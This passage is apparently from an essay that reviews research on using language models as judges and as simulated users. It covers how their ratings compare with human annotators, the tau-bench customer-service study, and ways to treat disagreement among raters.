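The judges did best on the items where people agreed, possibly for two reasons. When only two of five annotators chose the winning score, another five might well have chosen a different one, so some of the judges' errors on those items come from noise in the human labels. The unanimous items were probably also easier. Annotators agreed most about replies that were either chosen at random or reworded from the writer's line, and it is easy to tell that only the reworded ones match.

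On items where five people had independently given the same score, the judge using the 1–5 scale gave a different one 37 per cent of the time. Noise in the human scores is a weak explanation for these errors, though some of them may be only one point out. The yes-or-no judge's figures are higher partly because, with only two answers to choose from, it is more likely to match the human answer by chance.

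Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found more direct evidence that people and models disagree among themselves on the same items. They took 14 classification tasks from published political science research, such as deciding whether a text contained negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers and 13 language models classified every text using the same written rules.

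In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed more, their alpha with one another averaged 0.61, and all but one of the models had an average alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' averages with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Spearman's formula would predict that models agree with people more than people agree with one another if the models' labels were less noisy.

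Nakamura and colleagues also classed texts as clear when two of the researchers agreed on the label and ambiguous when they disagreed, then compared the models' labels with the third researcher's. In the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third researcher on about 89 per cent of clear texts and 66 per cent of ambiguous ones. This drop is hard to interpret because the third researcher's label is also less predictable when the other two disagree.

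Disagreement among the models avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any person's label. Two randomly chosen models gave different labels to 8 or 9 per cent of the texts on which the researchers all agreed, and to 26 or 27 per cent of those on which they disagreed. People and models evidently had trouble with the same texts.

That could mean that the texts were ambiguous or just difficult. To find out, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers. The researchers' improvement is weak evidence that unclear rules had caused the earlier disagreement, because they had written the new rules themselves and had seen the texts before. The models had neither advantage, so their results make unclear rules a likely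 cause, at least for this task. Two of the smaller models got worse with the longer instructions.

Dsouza and Kovatchev, by contrast, found almost no overlap between the chatbot answers that divided students and those that divided small language models. The researchers did not define "quality", so people and models may have applied different criteria. A written rule for classifying political texts leaves less room for such differences, so the political science results may not carry over to ratings of how good an assistant is.

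### Real and simulated customers

A simulated user has to behave like a person as well as rate like one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests both with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop in which the assistant has to follow company policy and make changes in a database. In the study, 451 people in the United States played the customers in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The assistant was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, giving 495 human conversations.

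After each conversation, the customer rated the assistant. GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the experience higher than people did. Its overall score was higher by 18 per cent of the scale's range, or about 0.7 points out of 5. It rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, and its willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It gave slightly lower ratings for whether the assistant had completed the task. The study examines only GPT-5.1's ratings in detail, but reports that the other models generally showed similar patterns.

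Random noise can't explain gaps of this size, because it largely cancels out over 495 conversations. But according to the method description, people and models rated the same conversations, so GPT-5.1 would have judged as an outside reader, while the people had taken part. Ratings from people who only read the conversations would show how much of the gap comes from this difference. In the Alexa Prize conversations, an expert reader was harsher than the users, so reading alone doesn't obviously make raters more generous.

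The study also scores how closely each simulator's ratings match people's, calculated as 100 minus the average gap as a percentage of the scale. The simulators score between 61.6 and 78.3, and a row labelled "Human (inter-ann.)" shows 97.4. This figure may not measure agreement between two people, as the label suggests, because their ratings would then have differed on average by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

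The study doesn't explain how it calculated the human figure of 97.4. According to the table's general description, the reported spread of 5.0 is the standard deviation across the three groups, but three scores that average 97.4 and are capped at 100 can't have a standard deviation above about 4.6. The 97.4 may compare group averages, in which individual differences cancel out.

*SimulatorArena* provides a more realistic baseline, which is how much two people's ratings differ. Two users of the same assistant on the same task differed by roughly 1.5 to 2 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a score of about 78 to 83 on this measure. Although the tasks and scales are different, the best simulators may be nearly as close to a given person's ratings as another person would be, but they would still be too generous on average.

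An automatic judge also screened the human ratings before they became the standard. GPT-5 checked whether each participant had played the role properly and whether the survey answers fitted the conversation, and the study kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject unusual but sincere ratings, the remaining ratings would understate how much participants differed.

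Simulated customers also made the assistant's task easier. The assistant passed the automatic check in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and up to 77.8 per cent of those with a simulated customer. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed fragments such as a name and postcode and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three. About 29 per cent of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's.

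Telling a simulator to act more like a person didn't solve this. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulators may still be useful for comparing assistants despite these differences. If every assistant gains equally from an easy simulated customer, the ranking will be correct even though the success rates are too high. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* can't test this, because people talked to only one assistant.

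### Agreement is not validity

High agreement shows that raters apply a similar standard, but not that the standard is good. Two groups can each be fairly consistent and still disagree with each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier examined ratings of news summaries by three experts and five crowd workers. Agreement (alpha) among the experts was 0.80 for factual consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. Among the crowd workers, it was about 0.5 for every quality. Between the two groups, it never exceeded 0.25.

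Some of the gap between the experts and the crowd workers may come from one group rating more severely, which lowers alpha. Still, a judge that agrees well with one group could agree poorly with the other. The best LLM judge had an alpha of 0.73 with the experts for factual consistency, but a researcher who had only the crowd workers' ratings might have rejected it.

Raters can also agree about something other than quality. In UPHELD, the scores for content and style measure how closely a reply resembles the scriptwriter's line. Annotators were told to give a reply no more than 3 out of 5 for content if it covered everything in the original but was wordier or more detailed, so a more helpful reply could lose points. GPT-3.5 scored higher than the newer GPT-4o, which Subasic and colleagues interpret as people preferring GPT-3.5's output. A follow-up check found GPT-4o's replies wordier and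 less engaging, so people may have liked them less, but the main scores can't show that.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people's overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes. Even when asked to mark mistakes directly, people noticed fewer of them in answers with a confident tone. A judge trained to match such scores would learn to reward confidence, which would increase its agreement with people.

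Nakamura and colleagues argue that when capable models agree with careful people as closely as people agree with one another, there is little reason to prefer human labels for their quality. The argument is reasonable when everyone applies the same written rule to a text. It works less well for satisfaction, because a user who found a conversation frustrating is not making an error that a more consistent judge could correct. A model's prediction that the user was frustrated can be confirmed only by asking the user.

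### What to do with disagreement

Many researchers treat disagreement between raters as noise and average their scores. The best argument for this is that people often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choice between two answers only 68 per cent of the time. Averaging reduces this noise without anyone having to explain it, and a developer who has to release one version of an assistant also needs a single verdict.

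The main difficulty is that an average can also hide a real dispute, like the psychiatrists' over whether an assistant must disclose that it is an AI. Using only the items on which all raters agree also removes these disputes from the test. The result then measures how a judge performs on clear cases, which may be a minority of the cases it will face (they were about a quarter in UPHELD).

Other researchers want to keep the whole distribution of scores. If 60 per cent of people like an answer and 40 per cent dislike it, a developer may want to offer a choice of styles. There is less reason to do so if 95 per cent like it. Disagreement can also reveal unclear instructions, as it did in the political science tasks.

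Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the final result as a range that reflects the uncertainty. Suppose 60 of 100 conversations are clearly satisfactory, 25 clearly unsatisfactory, and 15 could reasonably count as either. The share of satisfactory conversations is then between 60 and 75 per cent. To avoid reviewing every text by hand, they use disagreement among language models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, then have people review a random sample to correct the estimate. If many texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

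A language model's uncertainty can also be informative. When asked for a score, a model assigns a probability to each possible number, and developers usually keep only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this method with averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate at picking the answer people preferred in 92 of 120 comparisons.

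Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 for each of two answers, and the remaining 0.4 to a score of 8 for the first and 4 for the second. The most likely scores are tied, but the averages are 7.4 and 5.8. Ties like this explain much of the improvement from using the average. In one test, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 per cent of the pairs, and the average was right on about 72 per cent of those.

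On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons where the human voters were unanimous, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how the judge performs on disputed answers. They also tested how well the judge predicted the average vote on all 1,814, and using the average score reduced GPT-4o's mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. The discarded probabilities therefore contained some information about how divided people would be.

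The main problem with keeping the distribution of ratings is that a small panel can't separate taste from noise. Suppose five people have identical tastes, but each picks the answer they usually prefer only 80 per cent of the time. Each would repeat a choice 68 per cent of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. They would split three to two on about 26 per cent of items and all agree on only 33 per cent. A researcher who took every split as a difference in values would find many differences that didn't exist. Avoiding this requires many more raters per item or repeated ratings from the same people.

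The third approach replaces opinions with measured outcomes, such as whether a student solved the problem or a customer received the refund. The best argument for it is that users often can't see what went wrong. A customer who is told that a booking has changed can't check the airline's database, and a student may be happy with a confident wrong answer. Outcomes also don't depend on a rater's severity or expectations of the assistant.

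But somebody still has to decide which outcome counts as success, and the τ-bench study shows how hard that is. Its automatic check compares the final state of the database with the expected one. Among the conversations that failed this check, the human customers judged 70.6 per cent successful, compared with about 67 per cent among those that passed. Together with the overall pass rate, these figures imply that the check's result differed from the customers' judgement in nearly half of the conversations.

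Some of this disagreement arises because the check and the human ratings measure different things. If company policy forbids a refund, an assistant that politely refuses passes the check because the database is in the correct state, but the customer still doesn't get the refund. The check passed 81 per cent of the conversations in which customers said that policy had prevented the assistant from completing the task.

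The conversations that failed the check but that people considered successful are harder to explain. The customers may have missed real errors, or the assistant may have found an acceptable solution that the check didn't allow for. Some participants may also not have followed their instructions, and some τ-bench tasks have known faults. The study presents the figure as evidence that the check doesn't capture what people mean by success, but telling these explanations apart would require an audit of the failed conversations.

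Even a perfect outcome measure would miss some of what users care about. People gave almost the same ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and willingness to use the assistant again whether or not the conversation had passed the check. Many tasks also have no outcome to measure. The right tone for a letter of condolence, for example, is a matter of opinion, and the person who asked for the letter may disagree with the person who receives it.
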